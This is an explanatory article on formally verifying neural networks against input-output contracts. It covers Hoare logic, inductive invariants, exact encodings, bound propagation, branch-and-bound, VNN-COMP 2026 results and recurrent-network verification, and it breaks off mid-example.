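# Formal verification of neural network computations against input-output specifications

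## What does it mean to prove that a neural computation meets a contract?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. It began with computer programs, and researchers now apply it to neural networks, which are functions whose numerical parameters are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The requirement, called a contract, consists of a condition that defines the allowed inputs and a condition that the resulting outputs must satisfy. For a network that computes its output in a single pass, the proof concerns one fixed formula, which may be very large. Many other networks repeat a step, sometimes an unknown number of times, and proofs about them need an inductive invariant, a tool that program verification developed for loops.

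### Four kinds of neural computation

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector and applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give a small example. The network takes two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_2)$, and outputs the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third equals $x_2$, so the output is $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, the larger of the two inputs. The computation has no loop and takes the same amount of work for every input.

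A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden vector, between items. At step $t$ it computes

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $F$ is the same layer at every step, and it reads its output off $h_t$. Whatever one step hands to the next is the state of the computation. Here the state is $h_t$, a vector of fixed length.

The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses an operation called attention, which computes for each position a weighted average of vectors from different positions. Text generators use the decoder variant, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and each pass yields one next token. The surrounding software appends that token to the input and runs the network again until a special end token appears, so generation is also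 a recurrence. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the decoder as a recurrent network whose state is a table of the vectors that attention consults. The table gains a row with every token, so the state has no fixed size.

A chain-of-thought procedure is the same loop put to a particular use: the model writes intermediate tokens before it gives its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, define it in one line. With $S_0$ the user's input and $M$ the language model,

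$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". The text so far is the entire state. Implementations do store the attention vectors to save time, but the model could rebuild every one of them from the text. Levy and colleagues compare the arrangement to a person in front of a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who may add one word per interval.

Proving a contract is more complicated when a model chooses tokens at random. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) defines two versions of the procedure. One always appends the highest-scoring token, and the other draws a token at random according to the scores, so the same text can lead to different continuations. Levy and colleagues handle this by treating the random seed as part of the input. A contract must then either hold for every seed or specify a probability.

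### Contracts

The idea of attaching conditions to a computation is as old as stored-program computers. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace it to a talk of 1949 in which Alan Turing proposed that a programmer should write down "definite assertions which can be checked individually". Robert Floyd turned this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and two years later Tony Hoare gave it the notation that survives, the Hoare triple:

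$$\{P\}\; S\; \{Q\}$$

A program $S$ meets a contract if, whenever the precondition $P$ holds before $S$ runs, the postcondition $Q$ holds when it finishes. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) recounts that Bertrand Meyer gave the name "contract" to such a pair of conditions. It gives the example of a program that finds the maximum of a list. The precondition is that the list has at least one element, and the postcondition is that the returned value belongs to the list and that no element exceeds it. Both clauses of the postcondition are needed, because without the first, a program that always returns an enormous number would satisfy the postcondition.

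For a neural network $f$ the triple becomes a statement about a function. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

One counterexample, an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$, is enough to refute the contract. For example, the field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, includes a network that models an aircraft controller. The network receives five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and picks one of five advisories. Property 3 requires that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict". The precondition $P$ is a set of intervals for the five measurements, and the postcondition $Q$ is a constraint on the output scores.

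Those intervals contain infinitely many inputs, so a proof must cover cases that testing can't check one by one. Bollig has a second small network, the same shape as the first but with less tidy weights. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), all close to the larger input. Suppose the contract says that if both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output is within 0.1 of the larger one. The first two results satisfy it, and the third input lies outside the precondition. But at (10, 0) the network outputs 10.853, so the contract is false. The inputs that break it form a sliver along one edge of the square, covering less than 4% of its area. At least one of a thousand random tests would almost certainly fall in this sliver, but for a network with hundreds of inputs, the region of failure can be too small for any sampling to find.

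If the tolerance is weakened to 0.9, the contract can be proved by hand. Inside the square, two of the three hidden neurons can switch between zero and a positive value. They switch along the lines $x_1 = x_2$ and $1.13\,x_2 = 0.1\,x_1$, which cut the square into three triangles. On each triangle, the network and the true maximum are both linear, so the error is also linear and takes its extreme values at corners. The five corners have errors of 0.07, 0.042, −0.006, 0.011 and 0.853, so the absolute error is at most 0.853 everywhere in the square. Without the linearity argument, these five evaluations would only test five inputs. Solvers for single-pass networks automate this kind of reasoning.

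### Sound, complete, and deliberately imprecise

A verifier is a program that tries to settle whether a network meets a contract. It is sound if it never claims to have proved a contract that the network violates. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Neither property implies the other. For example, a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, because it settles nothing. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on program verification, builds on a verifier that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The paper requires both definite answers to be sound, so "true" guarantees that the contract holds and "false" guarantees that a counterexample exists.

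Verifiers are often incomplete by design, because exact reasoning takes a lot of computation. They replace the network's real behaviour with an over-approximation, a simpler set that includes everything the network can do and possibly more. For example, when both inputs to Bollig's exact maximum network are between 0 and 10, its first two hidden neurons each lie between 0 and 10 and the third is always zero. A verifier that keeps only these ranges, and not how the neurons depend on each other, computes an output range of 0 to 20, while the real range is 0 to 10. It can still prove that the output is at most 25, and this proof is valid because the computed range includes every real output. It cannot prove that the output is at most 10, although this is true. It has not refuted that claim either, because an output such as 15 occurs only in the over-approximation. The verifier must either return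 "unknown" or repeat the analysis with more detail.

Approximation in the other direction gives no proof. Some tools infer invariants from what was true in every observed run of a program, but Pinto and colleagues point out that these invariants are guaranteed only for those runs.

### Loops: being right, and stopping

Hoare's triple guarantees the postcondition only if the program finishes, so it can hold for a program that runs forever. Apt and Olderog illustrate this with Hoare's own example, a program that divides $x$ by $y$ by repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder $r$ to $x$ and a quotient $q$ to zero, and as long as $y \le r$ it subtracts $y$ from $r$ and adds one to $q$. The postcondition is that $x = r + y \cdot q$ and $r < y$. Hoare's proof requires only that the inputs be non-negative integers, so it allows $y = 0$, for which the program subtracts zero forever. The triple still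 holds in this case because the program never finishes with a result that violates the postcondition.

This is partial correctness, which means that if the computation ends, the result is right. Total correctness also requires that the computation end. Proving that it ends requires a termination measure (also called a ranking function), a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever. In the division program, the measure is $r$, and the precondition has to exclude $y = 0$.

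The distinction matters for text generation, but not for a recurrent network that reads a finite sequence, because that computation stops when the input ends. Bollig defines a transformer's output as the tokens before the first end token, and leaves the output undefined if there is none. A model that never generates an end token would therefore satisfy every partial-correctness contract.

How does one prove even partial correctness when the number of steps is unknown? Checking each step in turn would never finish. The way out is to find a statement $I$ about the state that stays true throughout. For a loop that repeats a body $S$ while a condition $B$ holds, there are three obligations:

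- **Initiation:** $P \Rightarrow I$. The statement holds at the start.
- **Preservation:** $\{I \wedge B\}\; S\; \{I\}$. If it holds before a step, it holds after that step. (Pinto and colleagues use the older name, consecution.)
- **Sufficiency:** $I \wedge \neg B \Rightarrow Q$. When the loop stops, the statement implies the postcondition.

A statement that meets the first two conditions is an inductive invariant. By induction, it holds after any number of steps, though we only have to check one step to prove it.

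Pinto and colleagues work through a loop that fits on a line. Start with $x = 0$ and $y = 100$. While $y$ is positive, add 3 to $x$ and subtract 5 from $y$. The postcondition is $x > y$. Their invariant is

$$5x + 3y = 300$$

Initiation holds because $5 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 100 = 300$ at the start. For preservation, if the equation holds before a step, the new values give $5(x+3) + 3(y-5) = 5x + 15 + 3y - 15 = 5x + 3y$, which is still 300. When the loop stops, $y \le 0$, so $5x = 300 - 3y \ge 300$. Therefore $x \ge 60$, and $x > y$.

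Other candidate invariants fail. The postcondition itself, $x > y$, is false at the start. The statement "true" holds at the start and after every step, but it is too weak to imply the postcondition. The statement $y \ge 0$ holds at every point the loop reaches, but it fails preservation, which must be shown for every state that satisfies the statement. One such state is $y = 3$, which the loop never reaches, and one step from there leads to $-2$. The stronger statement that $y$ is a non-negative multiple of 5 is preserved, because a positive multiple of 5 is at least 5 and subtracting 5 cannot make it negative. This invariant also proves termination, with $y$ as the measure. Since $y$ drops by 5 at each step and never falls below zero, the loop ends after at most 20 steps, and the contract holds in the sense of total correctness.

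A valid invariant can also be needlessly long. For this same loop, the program verifier UAutomizer produced an invariant of 603 characters with 21 alternatives, which is also the number of states the loop passes through. An invariant that lists cases grows with the number of steps, whereas the equation would stay the same length if $y$ started at a million and 300 became three million.

If the contract is true, a suitable invariant always exists. One is the set of all states from which every run that ends, ends with $Q$ true. This set meets all three obligations, and Apt and Olderog describe how a completeness proof for Hoare's logic rests on it. But its definition only restates the problem. A proof needs a description of this set, or of another that works, that is simple enough to check, and no algorithm can find one in every case. In the loop above, the description came from two variables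 with plain roles, whereas the state of a recurrent network is a vector of learned coordinates that nobody has labelled.

### What a contract can say

The most demanding contract specifies the exact function the network must compute, such as finding the maximum of its inputs or sorting them. Bollig observes that these are not typical tasks for machine learning, since ordinary programs already do them. Contracts that specify a safe range of outputs are more common. In ACAS Xu, for example, engineers who know the domain state which outputs are unacceptable in which situations. Such a contract leaves most of the network's behaviour open. Property 3 rules out only one of the five possible advisories.

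Robustness asks that small changes to an input make only small changes to the output. Around a given input $\hat{x}$, Cordeiro and colleagues write it as

$$\forall x:\; \|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \Rightarrow \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta$$

Because $\hat{x}$ is fixed, $f(\hat{x})$ is a known vector and this is an ordinary contract on one run of the network. The global version, which requires the same around every allowed input, compares two runs. Fairness, in Bollig's formulation, also compares two runs, since two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender must get the same decision. Equivalence is also a comparison, and requires two networks to give the same classification on a set of inputs. Proving it would let an engineer replace a large network with a small one. In theory these comparisons need no new method, since one can place two copies side by side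 and treat them as a single network with a doubled input. Current tools make this harder in practice, however. Cordeiro and colleagues report that VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing queries for network verifiers, can refer to only one network at a time.

Temporal properties describe a whole run, not just its result. In Bollig's example, a system variable may reach a critical threshold as long as it soon falls back below it. Such contracts suit controllers that are meant to run indefinitely and so have no final output to inspect.

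None of these forms can express what most people want from an image classifier, which is that it labels a picture "dog" when the picture shows a dog. No formula over pixel values is true of exactly the pictures of dogs, and Bollig remarks that if someone could write one, the network would probably be unnecessary. The precondition is also hard to write, because it should cover the images that the network will really encounter, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases this set has no precise definition either. The usual substitute is to prove robustness in small regions around the training examples. Such a proof establishes that the classification stays the same near a given photograph, but whether that classification is right depends on the label a person gave the photograph. If the person made a mistake and the network learned it, the proof can still succeed.

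## How is a computation of fixed length verified?

To check a contract, a verifier looks for a violation. For a network $f$ with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, it asks whether an allowed input leads to a forbidden output:

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x))$$

A solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if the contract holds, so engineers hope for "unsat". ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, so the query for Property 3 is whether any measurements inside the five intervals give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. For the robustness of an image classifier, the forbidden outputs are those that assign the image to a class other than the original image's class.

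The field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, states every problem in this form. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the query language VNN-LIB gained a second version this year. The new version allows one query to refer to several networks, which removes the restriction that Cordeiro and colleagues criticized in 2025.

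Most verifiers answer these queries with some mixture of exact encoding, bound propagation and case splitting.

### Encoding the network exactly

A ReLU network is almost a system of linear equations. The exception is the activation function, which follows one of two linear rules depending on the sign of its input. Bollig turns each ReLU neuron into a formula with a variable $z$ for its value before the activation and $y$ for its value after:

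$$z = b + \sum_j a_j x_j \;\wedge\; \big((z \le 0 \wedge y = 0) \vee (z > 0 \wedge y = z)\big)$$

Here the $a_j$ are the neuron's weights and $b$ is the constant it adds. The formula for the whole network joins these pieces, and its length grows only polynomially with the network's size. Adding $P$ and $\neg Q$ to this formula gives a question about linear inequalities connected by "and" and "or".

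A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can answer such a question. It picks one side of each "or" and checks whether the resulting inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, it backtracks and tries a different combination.

The alternative is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which an optimiser handles linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose we already know that $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. A variable $d$ that is either 0 or 1 then expresses the two cases:

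$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le u\,d,\qquad y \le z - l\,(1-d)$$

These inequalities force $y = z$ when $d = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $d = 0$. The encoding needs the limits $l$ and $u$, and tighter limits leave the optimiser less to search.

Bollig's maximum network computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$. Suppose both inputs lie in $[0,1]$ and the contract requires the output to be at most 1. Since $x_2$ is never negative, only $x_1 - x_2$ can have either sign. The output is $x_1$ if this difference is positive and $x_2$ otherwise. Neither can exceed 1, so the query is unsatisfiable and the contract holds. This check took two cases, but a network with $n$ such undecided neurons may require $2^n$.

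### Propagating bounds

Bound propagation avoids the cases by computing limits on every neuron, layer by layer. The simplest form uses one interval per neuron. As in the earlier example with inputs up to 10, this doubles the maximum network's true upper limit, giving 2 instead of 1 on the unit square. An output of 2 would require $x_2 = 0$ to maximise one neuron and $x_2 = 1$ to maximise the other, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same $x_2$.

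Linear bound propagation keeps some of this dependence by bounding each neuron with a linear expression in the inputs. When the range $[l, u]$ of a ReLU's input crosses zero, the tightest straight line above the function joins its values at the two ends:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

For $z = x_1 - x_2$ the range is $[-1, 1]$, so the line is $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. Adding $x_2$ gives an upper bound of $(x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2$ on the output, which is at most 1.5. Half of $x_2$ cancels, which can't happen with intervals. If the range had not crossed zero, the ReLU would have been linear over it and the bound would have been exact. All the imprecision comes from neurons whose range crosses zero, which are called unstable.

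The method consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). Some verifiers use richer sets instead. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which describe a set by a centre and several error terms that different neurons can share. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which describe a set by linear constraints on shared variables.

### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound starts by computing bounds that are quick to compute for the whole problem, and the verifier stops if they prove the specification. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into two branches, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, and computes new bounds for each. It drops any branch whose bounds prove the specification and splits the rest again. Once it has split every unstable neuron, each branch is linear and can be settled by a linear program,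 so the procedure is complete for ReLU networks.

The maximum network needs one split, on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. The output is $x_1$ in one branch and $x_2$ in the other, so the limit drops from 1.5 to the true value of 1. The split works only together with linear expressions, because plain intervals would still add the largest values of the two neurons and give 2 in the branch where $x_1 \ge x_2$.

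We can follow that proof because the weights are all 1, −1 or 0 and we know what the network is for. Bollig's other network has the same shape and computes

$$0.24\,\text{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,\text{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\text{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07$$

For the inputs (3, 2) the terms are 0.334, 1.646, 0.999 and 0.07, which add up to the 3.049 reported earlier. These numbers don't look like the computation of a maximum, but a verifier handles them in exactly the same way. Suppose the contract is that the output is at most 1.2 on the unit square. Intervals give a limit of 2.15 and linear bounds give 1.57, so neither proves it. Two neurons are unstable. Splitting the one with input $1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2$ gives limits of 1.148 and 1.069 in the two branches, which proves the contract. If the verifier had split the other unstable neuron, one branch would still have had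 a limit of 1.562. Much of the research on branch-and-bound concerns how to choose which neuron to split, because a poor choice doubles the work for almost no gain.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. If it cuts the unit square into squares of side $d$, it can use plain intervals to prove that the maximum network's output is at most $1 + d$. Proving a limit of 1.1 takes 100 squares, and this method cannot prove the exact limit of 1. With $n$ inputs the same grid has $10^n$ cells, so the method suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, but not image classifiers.

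Many tools search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. They start from an allowed input and follow the gradient of the output towards a violation, as an adversarial attack does. This search can't prove that a network meets its specification, but it takes little compute and often finds a violation.

### The worst case is NP-complete

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer. The query for a ReLU network with linear conditions is in NP because, given a certificate that lists the active case of each neuron, a linear program can check the rest. In the 2017 paper that introduced the SMT solver Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the query is NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can also be translated into it efficiently.

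One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, contains such a translation. Its instances start from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. The network has one input in $[0,1]$ per logical variable, and two kinds of hidden neuron suffice. A clause such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" becomes

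$$\text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$$

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, as long as every input is 0 or 1. To enforce that condition, the expression $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The query asks for an input at which all these terms vanish. A counterexample is then exactly a satisfying assignment. One hidden layer is enough for this, so depth isn't what makes the problem hard.

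No algorithm can settle every such query in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which few researchers believe. A counterexample always gives a short refutation of a false contract, but some true contracts probably have only extremely long proofs.

But NP-completeness describes only the worst case. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of cases. When researchers first posed the ten properties, verification took between seconds and days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The bounds fix most neurons to one case on the region being checked and eliminate most branches early.

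### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. In 2024, eight teams took part, and the main track had 12 benchmarks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). In 2025, there were again eight teams, with 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition, whose results the organisers presented in July, ranked 13 tools on 24 main-track benchmarks. These contained 3,373 queries about networks ranging in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

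α,β-CROWN won. It combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound, and switches to MILP for some smaller networks. It settled 3,164 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. NeuralSAT works like an SMT solver and records each combination of cases it has ruled out to avoid exploring that combination again. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

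SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of what branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples using gradients, then tries linear bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the winner has had years of engineering, but finding violations seems to need much less sophisticated methods than proving that there are none.

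The overall share hides large differences between benchmarks. These are the winner's results on eight of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a learned drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
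| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifiers trained for provable robustness | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In these results, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 contracts for the largest network, but some of those contracts let only one pixel of the image change. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its contracts. These contracts cover whole regions of the drone's state space, where many more neurons can be unstable than in a small neighbourhood of one image.

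The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network represents its function. For the Relusplitter benchmark, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. This doesn't change whether the network meets its specification, but it makes that harder to determine.

In the benchmark of robustly trained classifiers, unsettled queries leave it unknown which of two networks is more robust. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, a standard-width network was proved correct and robust on 66.04% of the images, and the verifier timed out on 6.58%. A wider version was more accurate on unmodified images, but was proved correct and robust on only 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33%. If both networks were in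 fact correct and robust on every image that timed out, the wider one would lead by 74.61% to 72.62%.

The 94% is not a share of the networks that engineers use. Proposers choose queries that are hard but not hopeless. For example, the CIFAR-100 set excludes every query that basic linear bound propagation could already prove. The vision transformers in the contest have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The winning team also proposed, alone or with others, seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks, although its narrow lead over Vibecheck suggests that this had little effect on the result.

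### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is itself a program and may have bugs. The contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, the organisers marked at least one answer as incorrect for each of eight tools. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT had 94 and the newcomer Agate had 955. These counts combine false proofs with faulty or missing counterexamples, which are less serious. Agate's author attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. SobolBox is unsound by design, since it sometimes declares a contract proved based on outputs it sampled and optimised, but only two of its answers were marked as incorrect.

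A tool with no recorded errors may still have produced false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and only notice a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample. To help catch such errors, SAT ReLU uses formulas whose answers are known, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient search. The winner's one incorrect answer and eight of NeuralSAT's were on SoundnessBench.

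Brix and colleagues document a clearer failure from 2024. The verifier Marabou passed queries about vision transformers to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no solution existed even where the benchmark's designers expected counterexamples. The remedy is for a verifier to output a proof that a small separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest.

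### Unrolling a recurrent network

The contest's overview of benchmarks lists no recurrent networks, although several of the tools support them. The usual approach is to remove the loop. If a recurrent network computes $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and reads a sequence of length $T$, one can substitute each step into the next:

$$h_T = F(\ldots F(F(h_0, x_1), x_2) \ldots, x_T)$$

Unrolling a recurrent network for $T$ steps produces a feed-forward network with $T$ copies of the same weights, each with its own input. Every method above applies to this network, but the guarantee covers only sequences of length $T$.

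The unrolled network grows with $T$. A recurrent network with 64 hidden neurons has 2,048 activations after 32 steps and up to $2^{2048}$ combinations of cases. The bounds also get looser, because an error made at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

The maximum network shows how this happens. If we use it as the step, it computes $h_t = \max(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, the largest number so far. Let every input lie in $[0,1]$ and start with $h_1 = x_1$, so the true limit on the state is always 1. Suppose the verifier has computed a limit $U$ on $h_{t-1}$. Intervals give $U + 1$ for the next step, because they add the largest values of two neurons. With linear bounds, the input to the unstable neuron, $h_{t-1} - x_t$, ranges over $[-1, U]$, and the line above the ReLU gives

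$$h_t \le \frac{U}{U+1}\,(h_{t-1} - x_t + 1) + x_t \;\le\; U + \frac{1}{U+1}$$

| Steps | True limit | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.79 |

Linear bounds slow the growth of the error but do not stop it. Splitting the unstable neuron at every step would restore the exact limit, but a verifier that keeps all the branches separate would have 512 branches after 10 steps and more than 500 million after 30. The error can grow much faster in a trained network than in this example, because the recurrent weights may enlarge it at each step.

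### Bounds for recurrent networks

POPQORN, a 2019 method, adapted linear bound propagation to recurrent networks. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) explains how it works and builds on it. The contract is robustness, which means that a classifier's predicted class must not change when each item in the input sequence moves by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

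The method starts with a forward pass, which computes a range for the input to every activation at every step. It then works backwards from the score of one class, which is a linear function of the last hidden vector. It replaces each activation in that vector with a straight line. For an upper bound on the score, this is the line above the activation where the coefficient is positive and the line below it where the coefficient is negative. The recurrence then expresses everything in terms of the previous hidden vector, and the procedure repeats until only the inputs are left. If $c_t$ is the vector of coefficients that multiplies the input at step $t$, the largest score that class $i$ can reach is at most

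$$\gamma_i^U = F_i^U(X_0) + \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|c_t\|_2$$

where $F_i^U$ is the linear upper bound and $X_0$ is the original sequence. A similar calculation gives a lower bound $\gamma_j^L$ for the predicted class $j$. If $\gamma_j^L$ exceeds $\gamma_i^U$ for every other class, the prediction is proved robust.

When this fails, Lin and Hong split unstable neurons, much as branch-and-bound does for feed-forward networks, but they must also choose the time step at which to split. They illustrate this choice with invented numbers for two steps. One neuron at step 1 has the range $[-0.04, 0.09]$ and another at step 2 has $[-0.02, 0.05]$. The predicted class scores at least 0.18 but a rival could reach 0.21, so the proof fails. The line above the ReLU overestimates it by up to 0.028 for the earlier neuron and 0.014 for the later one, and the earlier error also passes through another step.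 After splitting the earlier neuron, the predicted class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in one branch, and the bounds are 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. This proves the contract without splitting the later neuron.

When there are thousands of candidates, choosing among them must take little computation. Lin and Hong use SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, and compute the estimate from gradients. They rank the unstable neurons by this estimate and split the top five in order of time, so that each split also tightens the ranges at later steps. Splitting cannot make a smooth activation function such as tanh exactly linear, so in their experiments on gated networks they split at the point, not necessarily zero, that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines.

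They tested networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the first 50 examples of each dataset. One dataset consisted of CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences of 8 to 32 pieces, and the other of handwritten digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen strokes. For each example they raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed, and then tried refinement at that same value. These are the numbers of examples, out of 50, that refinement recovered for networks with 64 hidden neurons:

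| Dataset | Steps | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 3 | 6 |

Refinement helps on short sequences but less on longer ones. Lin and Hong attribute this to their fixed budget of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error when it has built up over more steps. Refinement also tends to help less in wider networks. With 128 hidden neurons and tanh, it recovered three pen-stroke examples at 30 steps, none at 35 or 40, and one at 45.

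The gain per example may also be small. An example counts as recovered if refinement succeeded at the first value of $\varepsilon$ where the plain bounds failed, so it is proved robust to a radius only 0.001 larger than the plain bounds could prove. The experiment did not measure how much larger the radius could become with refinement. A failure does not mean that the prediction is fragile, since the method is sound but incomplete. Refinement always took longer than the plain bounds, and the slowdown was greater for tanh, where the verifier has to compute new lines in every branch.

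The same pattern appeared in small LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what the hidden vector keeps. With eight hidden neurons, refinement recovered 22 of 40 failed examples at one step, 38 of 49 at two, 23 of 50 at four and 15 of 50 at seven. Each LSTM step adds several gates to approximate, so error builds up in fewer steps.

More splits or better lines would make it possible to verify more steps, but each additional step would still add work and error. The running maximum doesn't require this effort. If the state before a step and the new input are both at most 1, the larger of the two is also at most 1, and this holds at any step.

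## How does an invariant remove the dependence on the number of steps?

To prove that the running maximum of inputs between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1, a verifier only has to check one step from an arbitrary state in that range. In the previous section, branch-and-bound proved this property with a single split, treating the state and the new number as ordinary inputs. When those inputs represent one step of a loop, the same proof covers sequences of every length. If a verifier instead unrolls the loop and keeps its branches separate, the number of branches doubles with each additional step.

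The verifier avoids this work by treating the state as another free input, restricted only by the invariant, regardless of how the state was reached.

### The snapshot network

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, turned this idea into a procedure for recurrent ReLU networks. In their model, each recurrent neuron has a memory that holds its value from the previous step and starts at zero. They build a network without a loop in three steps:

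1. Turn every memory into an ordinary input, connected to the other neurons with the same weights as before.
2. Add one more input, $t$, for the time step. It feeds into no neuron and exists only so that constraints can mention it.
3. Add two constraints to the precondition: $t$ lies between 1 and the horizon $T$, and the memories satisfy an invariant $I$, which may depend on $t$.

They call the result a snapshot network because it describes a single moment of a run. It has one more neuron than the original network, regardless of the number of steps $T$, whereas unrolling multiplies the network's size by $T$.

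An ordinary verifier then checks two queries. The preservation query is whether the neurons' new values can violate $I$ at time $t+1$ if the memories satisfy $I$ at time $t$. The contract query is whether an allowed input and memories that satisfy $I$ can produce a forbidden output. If both queries are unsatisfiable and $I$ holds when all memories are zero, the contract holds at every step up to $T$.

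Their running example has one recurrent neuron, whose value is also the output:

$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

It adds up its inputs but never falls below zero, so the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The contract says that if every input lies between −3 and 3, the output stays below 16 for five steps. Write $m$ for the memory, which at time $t$ holds $h_{t-1}$. The invariant is

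$$m \le 3(t-1)$$

- **Initiation:** at $t = 1$ the memory is 0, and $3(t-1)$ is also 0.
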